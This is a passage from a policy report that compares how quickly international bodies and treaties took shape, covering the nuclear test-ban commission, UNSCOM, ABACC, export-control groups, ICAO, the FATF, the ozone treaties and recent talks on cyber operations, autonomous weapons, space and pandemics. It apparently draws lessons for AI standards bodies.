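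The entry-into-force rule matters a great deal. The dates on the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* page of the Dutch government's Treaty Database show that Gabon became the 65th state to ratify on 20 September 2000. If the CTBT had used the CWC's rule, it would have entered into force in March 2001, four and a half years after opening for signature and slightly longer than the CWC took. The comparison is rough because some governments might have hesitated longer if ratifying had bound them at once.

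Under that rule, the United States, China, India and Pakistan could have stayed outside the treaty and remained legally free to test. The negotiators who insisted on the list thought a ban without such countries was worth little. But the list gave each government on it a reason to wait for the others, and Russia justified withdrawing its ratification by pointing to the American refusal to ratify.

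### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The signatories set up a preparatory commission on 19 November 1996, and its secretariat started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997. They expected the commission to hand over to a permanent organization, the CTBTO, when the treaty entered into force. The commission has worked for almost thirty years and commonly uses the future organization's name. At the end of 2025 it had 325 staff, and its budget for that year was about $139 million.

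The commission has meanwhile built most of a global monitoring system. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones detect explosions at sea, and infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. By July 2026 the commission had certified 307 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first in October 2006, when the network was far from complete.

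The commission can do this because the treaty requires its monitoring system to be ready on the day the treaty enters into force, so engineers must build and run the network beforehand. Signatories pay annual contributions, and host countries allow stations on their territory. Some countries that have not ratified the treaty also take part, including China, where the commission certified another station in 2025. Governments have a reason to keep paying because the data are already useful, for example for tsunami warnings.

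The arrangement has weaknesses. Of the 89 host states, only 42 had a facility agreement with the commission in force at the end of 2025. Colombia did not ratify until 2008, and declared on ratifying that it owed no money under the treaty before entry into force. The commission also has no right to carry out on-site inspections, so if the network recorded a suspicious tremor, members would have the data but could not send a team to the site. Its inspectors can only practise, and their last full-scale field exercise before 2026 was in 2014.

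| Clock starts at | Signature (September 1996) | Secretariat at work (March 1997) | Entry into force (open in October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian proposal (April 1954) | 42.5 years | 43.0 years | more than 72 years |
| Geneva talks (January 1994) | 2.7 years | 3.1 years | more than 32 years |
| Signature (September 1996) | – | 0.5 years | more than 30 years |

Under this report's definition, the commission is an international body because it has a mandate, staff and members. It is larger than many organizations whose treaties are in force, and it does most of the monitoring its founders wanted, so the CTBT is not simply a failure. But the commission is not yet the inspectorate the treaty describes, and its members have not accepted the legal duties that would come with one.

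How to count the CTBT depends on what is being forecast. If the forecast is about a staffed monitoring body, the CTBT is a success that took about three years from the start of talks. It is still an open case, after more than thirty years, if the forecast is about a treaty in force or a right to inspect. A government that wants an institution quickly could learn from the commission that useful technical work can start soon after signature, even when ratification stalls. But the commission's monitoring relies on sensors that work from a distance, and many other activities give off nothing such sensors could detect.

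### Iraq: inspectors imposed after a war

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) in a single vote on 3 April 1991. The same resolution, Resolution 687, set the terms for ending the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under UNSCOM's supervision, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear programme. Iraq accepted the terms three days later. IAEA inspectors arrived in mid-May, and UNSCOM's first chemical weapons team followed in June, less than ten weeks after the vote.

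UNSCOM started faster than any other inspectorate in this history. Iraq had just lost a war and could not sell its oil freely until it complied, so its consent was close to a formality. The Council's decision, which all five permanent members voted for, bound Iraq at once, without signatures or ratifications. UNSCOM borrowed its experts from governments, and its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, had earlier chaired the chemical weapons talks in Geneva. It could draw on people who had spent years working out how to inspect such weapons.

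UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. But even with far stronger powers than the OPCW would have, it needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. Iraq cooperated less as time passed after the war. By 1997 the dispute was so serious that military intervention was a real possibility, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies conflict and arms. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned under UNSCOM's name.

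This route works only against a country that the Security Council is willing and able to coerce. Because of the veto, the Council could not impose inspectors on the United States, China or Russia, or on a close ally that one of them chose to protect. The route was fast because it followed a defeat in war, which planners cannot count on and would not want.

### Argentina and Brazil: two neighbours inspect each other

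Two rivals, Brazil and Argentina, created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) by agreement. In the 1970s and early 1980s both countries had military governments and secretly developed ways to enrich uranium. Each worried that the other might build a bomb, and neither belonged to the NPT.

Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, their countries' first civilian presidents after military rule, began to repair relations. In November 1985 they issued a joint declaration on nuclear cooperation and set up a working group. Over the next three years they visited each other's enrichment plants, which had been closely guarded secrets. In November 1990 their successors announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material. The two governments signed the agreement creating ABACC on 18 July 1991. It entered into force on 12 December,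 and the agency began work in 1992.

| Clock starts at | Months to signature (July 1991) | Months to entry into force (December 1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration (November 1985) | 68 | 72 |
| Agreement on a common system (November 1990) | 8 | 12 |

ABACC took only a year to create once both presidents wanted a common system, but that year followed five years of visits and technical contacts. It was also easy to design because it had only two members, with programmes of similar size, and they could adapt the IAEA's existing methods. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and vice versa, so each country can see for itself what the other is doing. A further agreement with the IAEA, in force from March 1994, gave outsiders assurance as well.

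Politics mattered at least as much. Neither country had built a bomb, so neither had to disarm. The new civilian governments wanted more control over their armed forces, and opening the secret programmes helped them get it. Both also wanted better access to foreign technology, which suppliers were reluctant to sell to countries without full safeguards.

Rivals that already depend on a dangerous technology would have more to lose by opening their sites. If one of them were well ahead, mutual inspection would also reveal more of its secrets than of the other's. Two governments can still reach an agreement more easily than 44, and ABACC is a reason to take bilateral inspection seriously. ABACC is weaker evidence that rivals could set up such inspections in a year, because Argentina and Brazil had largely stopped treating each other as enemies before they created it.

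## Faster routes, 1944 to 2009: supplier groups, standard-setters and the ozone treaty

Inspectorates that rival powers accepted voluntarily have taken most of a decade to start work. States created several other bodies faster, usually within three years, by doing without a universal treaty, inspectors or both. Some of these bodies have considerable influence over countries that never joined them, mainly because their members control a market that other countries need.

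### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. It had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. The NPT already required its parties to export nuclear material and specialized equipment only under IAEA safeguards. Since 1971 a committee of fifteen exporting states, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, had met informally in Vienna to decide which equipment this covered. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), the IAEA published the committee's list in September 1974. It became known as the "trigger list" because selling a listed item triggers safeguards. But the list left out technology, such as designs and know-how. In addition, France, a major exporter, belonged to neither the committee nor the NPT.

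American officials had proposed wider talks among suppliers in March 1974, two months before the Indian test. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), Kissinger, the secretary of state, approved the plan on 2 August. His advisers offered him either a large public conference or a discreet meeting of the most advanced exporters, and he chose the latter. By late December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend, but West Germany would come only if France did.

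French diplomats feared that other countries would accuse France of joining a "cartel", and that its partners would press it to accept NPT rules it had rejected. In April 1975 Kissinger promised them that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet in confidence. Seven governments (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany) met in London that month, eleven months after the test. They finished their guidelines seven months later, in early November.

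The promises to France limited what the group could do. Canada wanted exporters to supply only countries that had placed all their nuclear plants under safeguards. France refused, so the guidelines required safeguards only on the exports and the material they produced. The group stopped meeting in 1978, partly because of this dispute, and did not become active again until 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. In 1992 it adopted the condition that Canada had wanted seventeen years earlier, according to the NPT Briefing Book. It also began to control dual-use equipment, which the original rules had not covered. British officials had discovered in 1978–79 that the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan's network was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that can run enrichment centrifuges.

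The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members and still revises its lists. The changes it agreed in 2025 included new limits for turboexpanders, a type of industrial cooling machine (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Each government applies the guidelines through its own laws and decides whether to grant each licence, without a group vote on individual sales. The original seven members therefore had no treaty to ratify.

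### Chemicals, missiles and conventional arms

The UN investigators who confirmed Iraq's use of chemical weapons in early 1984 also found that it had obtained some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several countries restricted exports of such chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers tried to get around them. In April 1985, according to an older version of the Australia Group's history, Australia suggested a meeting, and fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June. The meeting took two months to arrange but produced very little. The Australia Group's present account records only an agreement that it was worth exploring how to make existing controls more effective.

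The group later developed common control lists, and in the early 1990s it extended them to biological agents. By July 2025 it had 42 member countries and the European Union, with Australia as its permanent chair and secretariat, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *40th anniversary of the Australia Group* (2025). Using one member's foreign ministry as the secretariat means that states don't have to found a new organization.

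The Missile Technology Control Regime took longer. On 16 April 1987 the seven G7 allies announced common rules for exporting equipment that could help build missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. In *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, Speier (1995), who had worked on missile non-proliferation at the US Defense Department, dates the negotiations from 1982. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, published by New Paradigms Forum, dates them from 1983 and says five countries took part before Canada and Japan joined. Whichever date is right, seven allies with no treaty to ratify took about as long as the much larger and more divided group that created the IAEA.

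No single event had made missiles urgent, which may partly explain the delay. Commercial interests probably mattered too. In its announcement (Reagan Library, 1987), the United States stressed that common rules would keep any of the seven from gaining a commercial advantage and were not meant to hinder civilian space programmes. A rocket that can launch a satellite can usually also carry a warhead, so it was hard to define what the seven should stop selling.

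The fourth group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional weapons and a wide range of dual-use goods. It replaced COCOM, through which 17 Western and allied governments had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. Any member could veto another's sale. On 16 November 1993 the members agreed to close COCOM and set up a broader arrangement, which they hoped to have ready when COCOM ended on 31 March 1994.

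They missed that date by more than two years. Russia and four Central European countries joined the talks in September 1995, and 28 governments reached an agreement that December. The first full meeting, in April 1996, broke off because members could not reach consensus, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history. In July, 33 founding members approved the basic document, and in November they began applying the new lists, almost three years after the decision to replace COCOM.

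To bring Russia in, the founders gave up COCOM's main power. Under the new rules no government could veto another's exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*. The arrangement was still "far from fully operational" in December 1996, according to Walkling's *Wassenaar Members End Plenary; First Data Exchange Falls Short*. Members had not agreed on who should run the secretariat in Vienna, and their first exchange of information on exports was disappointing.

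### Why suppliers could agree

Exporters had a practical reason to coordinate, since a government that refused a sale on its own might lose the business to a less careful competitor. Common rules reduced that risk. The rules mainly restricted what other countries could buy, so members did not have to let new inspectors into their own plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also did not need its own inspectors, because the IAEA already had them.

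These interests could even lead rivals to cooperate. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it, too, wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It agreed with the United States on this subject more than France did.

Developing countries have long objected that supplier groups are clubs that write rules for everyone else. The nuclear group's members published their guidelines in 1978 partly to answer the charge that they were a secret cartel. The same complaint later complicated the chemical weapons talks and the negotiations on a BWC protocol. A supplier group that starts quickly can therefore make a wider treaty harder to reach.

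Supplier groups can also delay a weapons programme without stopping it. George Vest, the American official who led the nuclear talks, admitted in 1976 that the guidelines could not prevent a country from developing the technology itself. Murphy (2017), writing on the missile group's website, credits the group with significantly reducing the supply of missile technology. This claim is hard to test because nobody knows which sales would have gone through without the rules.

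Most of these groups are informal arrangements by this report's definition, because they have no organization of their own. Wassenaar comes closest to being an international body, since it has a small secretariat.

### Civil aviation

Rules for civil aviation came from a treaty, but governments agreed on it quickly. The Second World War had produced large aircraft, trained crews and airfields on every continent, and airlines would soon want to use them. The United States invited other governments to a conference in Chicago, which opened on 1 November 1944. Fifty-two states took part, but the Soviet Union withdrew just before the opening.

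The delegates disagreed about who should control international routes. The United States, which had most of the transport aircraft, wanted airlines to compete freely. Britain wanted an international authority to share out routes and limit the number of flights. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international organization own and run the main long-distance services, which would have made that organization an owner in this report's terms. The conference rejected that plan and left most of the dispute to be settled later in deals between pairs of countries.

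The conference could then agree on technical matters, where every government wanted roughly the same thing. Pilots needed compatible radio procedures and landing signals wherever they flew. After five weeks, on 7 December, delegates signed the convention and an interim agreement that created a provisional organization, which legally came into existence on 6 June 1945, seven months after the conference opened. ICAO replaced it on 4 April 1947, thirty days after the 26th ratification, and adopted its first formal standards a year later. ICAO also had an earlier model, because a commission created in 1919 had already written air rules for many countries.

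ICAO's council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, so no single state can block one. But a state that cannot or will not follow a standard can notify ICAO of the difference and keep its own practice. This option made majority voting easier for states to accept. ICAO also had no compulsory system for checking whether governments enforced its safety standards until 1999, more than 50 years after the Chicago Convention was signed.

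In 1992 the United States began to enforce the standards itself by assessing whether foreign governments supervised their airlines as ICAO required. If a government failed, its airlines could not start new services to the United States. The European Union later banned unsafe airlines from its airspace. For an airline that depends on American or European routes, this pressure is probably stronger than anything ICAO can apply.

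### How the Financial Action Task Force reaches non-members

The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force at their Paris summit in July 1989 because they were worried about banks laundering drug money. Its original members were fifteen countries and the European Commission. By April 1990, nine months after the summit, the task force had published forty recommendations, including that governments make money laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

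The recommendations are not a treaty, but few governments can safely ignore them. Teams of officials from other countries examine a country's laws, visit it and publish a report on how well it enforces them. The task force organises these reviews for its own members, and regional groups do so for most other countries. If a country's failings are serious enough, the task force puts it on a public list. Task force members then tell their banks to take extra care with customers from that country and, in the worst cases, to restrict business with it.

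Banks apply much of the remaining pressure. A bank in a small country needs accounts at larger banks abroad to move dollars or euros, and the larger banks may close those accounts if checking the payments costs more than they earn from them. So although the task force cannot fine a government that never joined, it can make trade and borrowing harder and more expensive for that country's companies.

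In June 2000 the task force named fifteen countries and territories as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel, the Philippines and the Cayman Islands. Many of them passed new laws to get off the list. Russia was removed in 2002 and joined the task force the following year. In October 2006 the task force removed the last of the 23 places it had listed under this programme, and it then developed the lists it uses today.

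These results suggest that listing can change laws, although changing how officials and banks behave is harder. The task force took nine months to issue its first recommendations but almost eleven years to publish its first general list, so the nine months are a poor guide to how long this power took to develop. The power relied on the large financial centres being members, so a similar group of small countries would have had little effect. Ho and colleagues cite the task force and ICAO as models for an organization that would set AI standards.

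### The Financial Stability Board

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and the worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed. Two months later, G20 leaders called for more countries to join the Financial Stability Forum, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. On 2 April 2009, less than seven months after Lehman's failure, they turned it into the Financial Stability Board, with a wider membership and a stronger mandate. The board held its first meeting in June.

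The board started quickly because the forum already had a secretariat in Basel and ten years of experience. The G7 had also taken only months to create the forum, in early 1999, after a financial crisis in Asia. The board coordinates financial rules and reviews how its members apply them, but its decisions are not legally binding. As with the OPCW in Syria, governments could respond within months because an organization already existed, though the board's powers are much weaker than the OPCW's.

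### Ozone: an empty framework, then a protocol

The ozone treaties are the best example of a fast environmental agreement with real obligations. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments began negotiating in January 1982 but could not agree on cuts. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most uses of CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a limit on production capacity, which would have cost its producers little for some time.

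States settled for a framework convention, which they signed in Vienna on 22 March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information, and set out how they could later add protocols with specific obligations. It did not require anyone to reduce CFCs, so a government could join without knowing what the cuts would cost. When negotiators returned to the harder questions, they already had a legal structure and a forum.

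Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Talks on a protocol opened in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, after at least eleven states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

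| Clock starts at | Months to signature of the protocol (September 1987) | Months to entry into force (January 1989) |
|---|---|---|
| First treaty talks (January 1982) | 68 | 84 |
| Framework convention (March 1985) | 30 | 45 |
| Protocol talks (December 1986) | 9 | 25 |

The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. From 1990 its parties could not import CFCs from non-parties, and later they could not export CFCs to them either. The ban eventually extended to products containing them, such as refrigerators. A country that hoped to profit by staying outside would therefore lose much of its market, and each new party made staying outside less attractive. In 1990 the parties added a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined over the next two years. By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

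Members can also tighten the cuts on gases already covered without another round of ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, a large enough majority can adopt a change that binds every member. In this respect the protocol has more power over its members than any of the supplier groups has over its own.

The Montreal Protocol has no permanent inspectors. Parties report their own production and trade, and scientists measure the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 these measurements showed that someone was making a banned CFC, and the next year scientists traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China. As with the test ban, this monitoring works because outsiders can detect evidence of violations from a distance.

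Ozone was probably an unusually easy problem. A few companies made most of the gases, and Du Pont, the largest producer, had announced its support for international limits in 1986. Substitutes were being developed. The same method worked much more slowly for climate change, where fossil fuels were central to every economy. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol entered into force only in 2005, without the United States. An early framework agreement is therefore a poor guide to when binding rules will follow.

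### The climate panel

The IPCC was quicker to create because it would only assess evidence. In 1985 scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, warned that warming could be greater than at any time in human history and urged governments to consider a treaty. The American government wanted governments to oversee an assessment rather than leave it to independent scientists. In mid-1987 the governing bodies of the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme asked for a mechanism to carry out such an assessment. The panel first met in November 1988, about 17 months later, and finished its first report in 1990.

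The two parent organizations provided the secretariat, and governments had no new treaty to ratify. Governments also kept some control over the conclusions, because their delegates review the summaries for policymakers line by line. This slows the work and can weaken the wording, but governments find it harder to dismiss a text they have approved.

### What the faster bodies can do

The table compares these bodies by speed and power. The intervals do not all measure the same step, because some bodies had no treaty and others had no clear trigger event.

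| Body | Interval | Length in months | Who checks the members | Can one member block a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Indian test to guidelines | 18 | No inspectors of its own | Yes |
| Australia Group | UN finding to first meeting | About 15 | No inspectors of its own | Yes |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | First talks to guidelines | About 50, depending on the start | No inspectors of its own | Yes |
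| Wassenaar Arrangement | Decision to replace COCOM to basic document | 32 | No inspectors of its own | Yes |
| ICAO | Chicago conference to permanent body | 29 | ICAO auditors, since the 1990s | No, but it can opt out of a standard |
| Financial Action Task Force | Paris summit to recommendations | 9 | Visiting officials from other countries | Formally yes, less so in practice |
| Financial Stability Board | Lehman's failure to founding | 7 | Other members, through peer reviews | Yes |
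| Montreal Protocol | First treaty talks to entry into force | 84 | Members' own reports and atmospheric data | No |
| IPCC | Formal request to first meeting | 17 | No obligations to check | It can delay a summary |

None of these bodies has inspectors who can search a country for a secret programme. ICAO's auditors and the task force's assessors visit by arrangement and mostly examine how a government supervises its own companies. Such visits are useful when governments broadly want to comply, but they would have done little to expose Biopreparat or Iraq's enrichment work.

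The bodies that can put real pressure on a government do so through access to markets. This works best when the country needs the members more than they need it, so it is much weaker against a large economy or a country that can make the goods itself. When the Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it did not put Russia on its blacklist, although Ukraine had asked it to.

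Requiring consensus probably helped several groups to start, since it reassured reluctant members such as France in 1975, but it has made the groups harder to change. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has obstructed updates to Wassenaar's control lists, and that the arrangement has no procedure for expelling it. Other members have responded by agreeing on extra controls among themselves. The task force has been more flexible. In 2018 it placed Pakistan under increased monitoring despite opposition from Turkey, reportedly the last member to hold out.

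Four of these bodies started without the main rivals of the states that founded them. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, and the founders of the Australia Group, the missile group and the Financial Action Task Force were all American allies or friendly neutral countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the clearest case of the superpowers founding a body together within two years. They could do so because its rules restricted their exports but not their own weapons.

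## Talks since 1998 on cyber operations, autonomous weapons, space and pandemics

Talks on cyber operations, autonomous weapons and weapons in space concern what the major powers themselves may do, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not restrict the superpowers' own weapons. After 13 to 45 years, none of these talks has produced a binding treaty or an inspectorate. Pandemic talks have gone further, but governments still cannot sign the agreement that the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2025.

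### Cyber operations: 27 years to a permanent forum

In September 1998 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN secretary-general about the danger of an arms race in information technology. That December the General Assembly adopted a short Russian resolution without a vote. The Assembly asked governments whether the world needed new principles on the subject, but did not create a body.

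A group of government experts began work in 2004, again on Russia's initiative, according to Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии*. The first group ended without a report because it needed consensus and didn't reach it. A later group agreed in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace, and another agreed in 2015 on eleven voluntary norms, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The next group broke up in June 2017 over how the laws of self-defence and war apply to cyberspace.

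In the weeks around that failure, the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russian military intelligence, cost companies billions of dollars. Governments remained divided after the attacks, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival groups, an American-backed group of selected experts and a Russian-backed working group open to every member state.

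The open format continued in a second working group, which finished in July 2025 with a consensus report. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* calls the text watered down, but the report settled the rivalry by providing for a single permanent successor. The General Assembly created that successor, the Global Mechanism, in late 2025. It held an organizational session in March 2026, a little over 27 years after the first resolution, and its first substantive meeting that July.

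UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the mechanism as a permanent forum for discussions led by states. Governments meet in plenary and in thematic groups, and they maintain a directory of officials to contact about an incident. The mechanism takes decisions by consensus, and it cannot investigate an attack, name the attacker or penalize anyone. It falls just short of this report's definition of an international body because it has no staff of its own; the UN's disarmament office provides the secretariat.

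At the July meeting, Russia and several other countries wanted new rules to be legally binding, while the United States and most Western states wanted them voluntary. *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion article on CircleID, argues that the existing rules are the more urgent problem. States have agreed since 2015 not to knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations, but the article says nobody has ever applied this rule. Governments can use the mechanism to complain about that, but it gives them no new way to fix it.

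*Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that a single state can also veto a non-governmental organization's participation, and that governments blocked 50 of the 92 that applied. Russia objected to 43. Russian officials say applicants should be objective and unbiased, and Kommersant reports that European countries rejected some Russian organizations too.

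### Autonomous weapons: from "negotiate" to "develop"

Autonomous weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets, without a human choosing each one. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. In November 2013 its members agreed to hold informal expert talks, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The members then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

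The CCW decides by consensus, and by 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) was already describing the group's results as missed opportunities. In October 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026. The following month the members instead gave the group until 2026 to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group would meet for only ten days a year. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision locked in a low level of ambition for three years.

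Supporters of a treaty also went to the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and later votes led to informal talks in New York. In October 2026 a resolution calling for negotiations won 163 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China was among the nine that abstained. These resolutions are not binding, but the votes show support that is hard to see in talks that require consensus.

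The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and requires enough human judgement and control to comply with the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions the design of the weapons, or whether their behaviour is predictable and traceable. By then 70 CCW members, a majority, supported negotiating a treaty.

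Russia's remarks at the following week's preparatory meeting help to explain why it accepted the report. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate welcomed the report and called the CCW the best place for the subject. He also said that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the group should remain a forum for discussion. Russia has a veto in the CCW, which gives it good reason to prefer that forum if it does not want new rules.

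The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia immediately objected to the participation of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups, so the members could not adopt an agenda. Russia had raised the same objection at meetings on biological weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text.

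In talks that ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, delegates gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing Swiss radio and television, that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

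Russia led the opposition, but RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays *The Guardian*, also names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had stalled on purpose, while the American delegation looked for a text that everyone could accept. If Russia had dropped its objections, the conference might have produced a stronger mandate, but several other developers of these weapons would still have resisted a treaty.

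### Space: what counts as a weapon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons. In August 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against placing weapons of any kind in space. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva put the subject on its agenda the next year. The conference works by consensus and has not negotiated any treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

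In 2008, Russia and China presented a new draft that would ban weapons in orbit and the use of force against satellites, and they revised it in 2014. The United States objected that it contained no verification system and left governments free to build and test ground-launched missiles that hit satellites. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in January 2007, and Russia did the same in November 2021.

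Space weapons are hard to define because a satellite that can grab another to repair or refuel it can also disable it. An interceptor designed to stop a nuclear warhead may also be able to hit a satellite. A treaty could define a weapon by its purpose, as the biological and chemical conventions do, but nobody can tell a satellite's purpose by looking at it through a telescope. Inspectors could examine satellites before launch, but only if governments agreed to reveal their most secret military equipment.

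Western governments have therefore proposed rules on behaviour, which others can observe. The clearest example is a pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests, which leave debris that radar can track. The United States made this pledge in April 2022, and 38 states have now done so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. In a 2023 debate summarized in the UN's *Outer Space Becoming Contested Domain for Supremacy*, Pakistan's delegate objected that rules on behaviour alone would ignore the weapons themselves. The Czech delegate warned that a treaty might reflect only the technology of the day.

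Each approach also suits its sponsors. The Russian–Chinese draft would rule out American missile interceptors in orbit but not ground-based missiles. The pledge restricts ground-based missiles but not interceptors in orbit, and the United States had already carried out its own destructive tests. TASS's *Russian envoy cautions US, West against triggering arms race in outer space* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Russia's ambassador again called for a binding ban, citing Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system.

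The dispute has also split the forums. A working group on behaviour in space ended in 2023 without an agreed report, and Britain blamed Russia for blocking it, according to the UN's *First Committee Told Certain States Declaring Outer Space 'a War-Fighting Domain'*. The two camps planned separate groups, as they had on cyber operations, but later merged them into one, which is due to work until 2028 and covers both binding and voluntary measures. The talks have lasted 45 years and have so far produced pledges and this new working group.

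### Pandemics: a test of speed after a catastrophe

The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. It estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in the first two years. In November 2020 Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, proposed a treaty to prepare for the next pandemic. The World Health Assembly, where all WHO members have a vote, launched negotiations at a special session on 1 December 2021.

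Negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement aimed to finish by May 2024 and missed that date by a year. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none, with 11 abstentions. It commits governments to better surveillance, stronger health systems and fairer access to vaccines. It does not create an inspectorate, and under its terms the WHO cannot order lockdowns or vaccinations.

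The assembly could adopt the agreement only because the negotiators had postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens. Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus quickly to develop tests and vaccines. Many of the countries likely to supply this material want guaranteed vaccines in return, because they waited a long time for doses in 2021. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation, but negotiators have to turn this into contracts through the annex.

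Developed countries want to let users download pathogen sequences anonymously. Critics say this would make the bargain unenforceable because nobody could tell which company had used which data, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Drug companies reasonably worry that registration and contracts could slow research when it is most urgent.

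Governments were supposed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2026 but extended the deadline by a year. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. After another round of talks in November, governments repeated their promise to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

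Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Its adoption in 2025 was therefore an earlier step than signature in the other cases, and treating it as the end of the talks would make them look faster than they were.

| Clock starts at | Months to adoption (May 2025) | Months to signature (open in November 2026) |
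|---|---|---|
| WHO emergency declaration (January 2020) | 64 | more than 81 |
| European proposal (November 2020) | 54 | more than 71 |
| Launch of negotiations (December 2021) | 42 | more than 59 |

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO and told officials to stop negotiating the agreement. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The order may have encouraged the remaining governments to show that they could still agree, since they settled the main text within three months. But the WHO lost its largest contributor, a country that is home to many of the companies whose vaccines the annex is meant to share.

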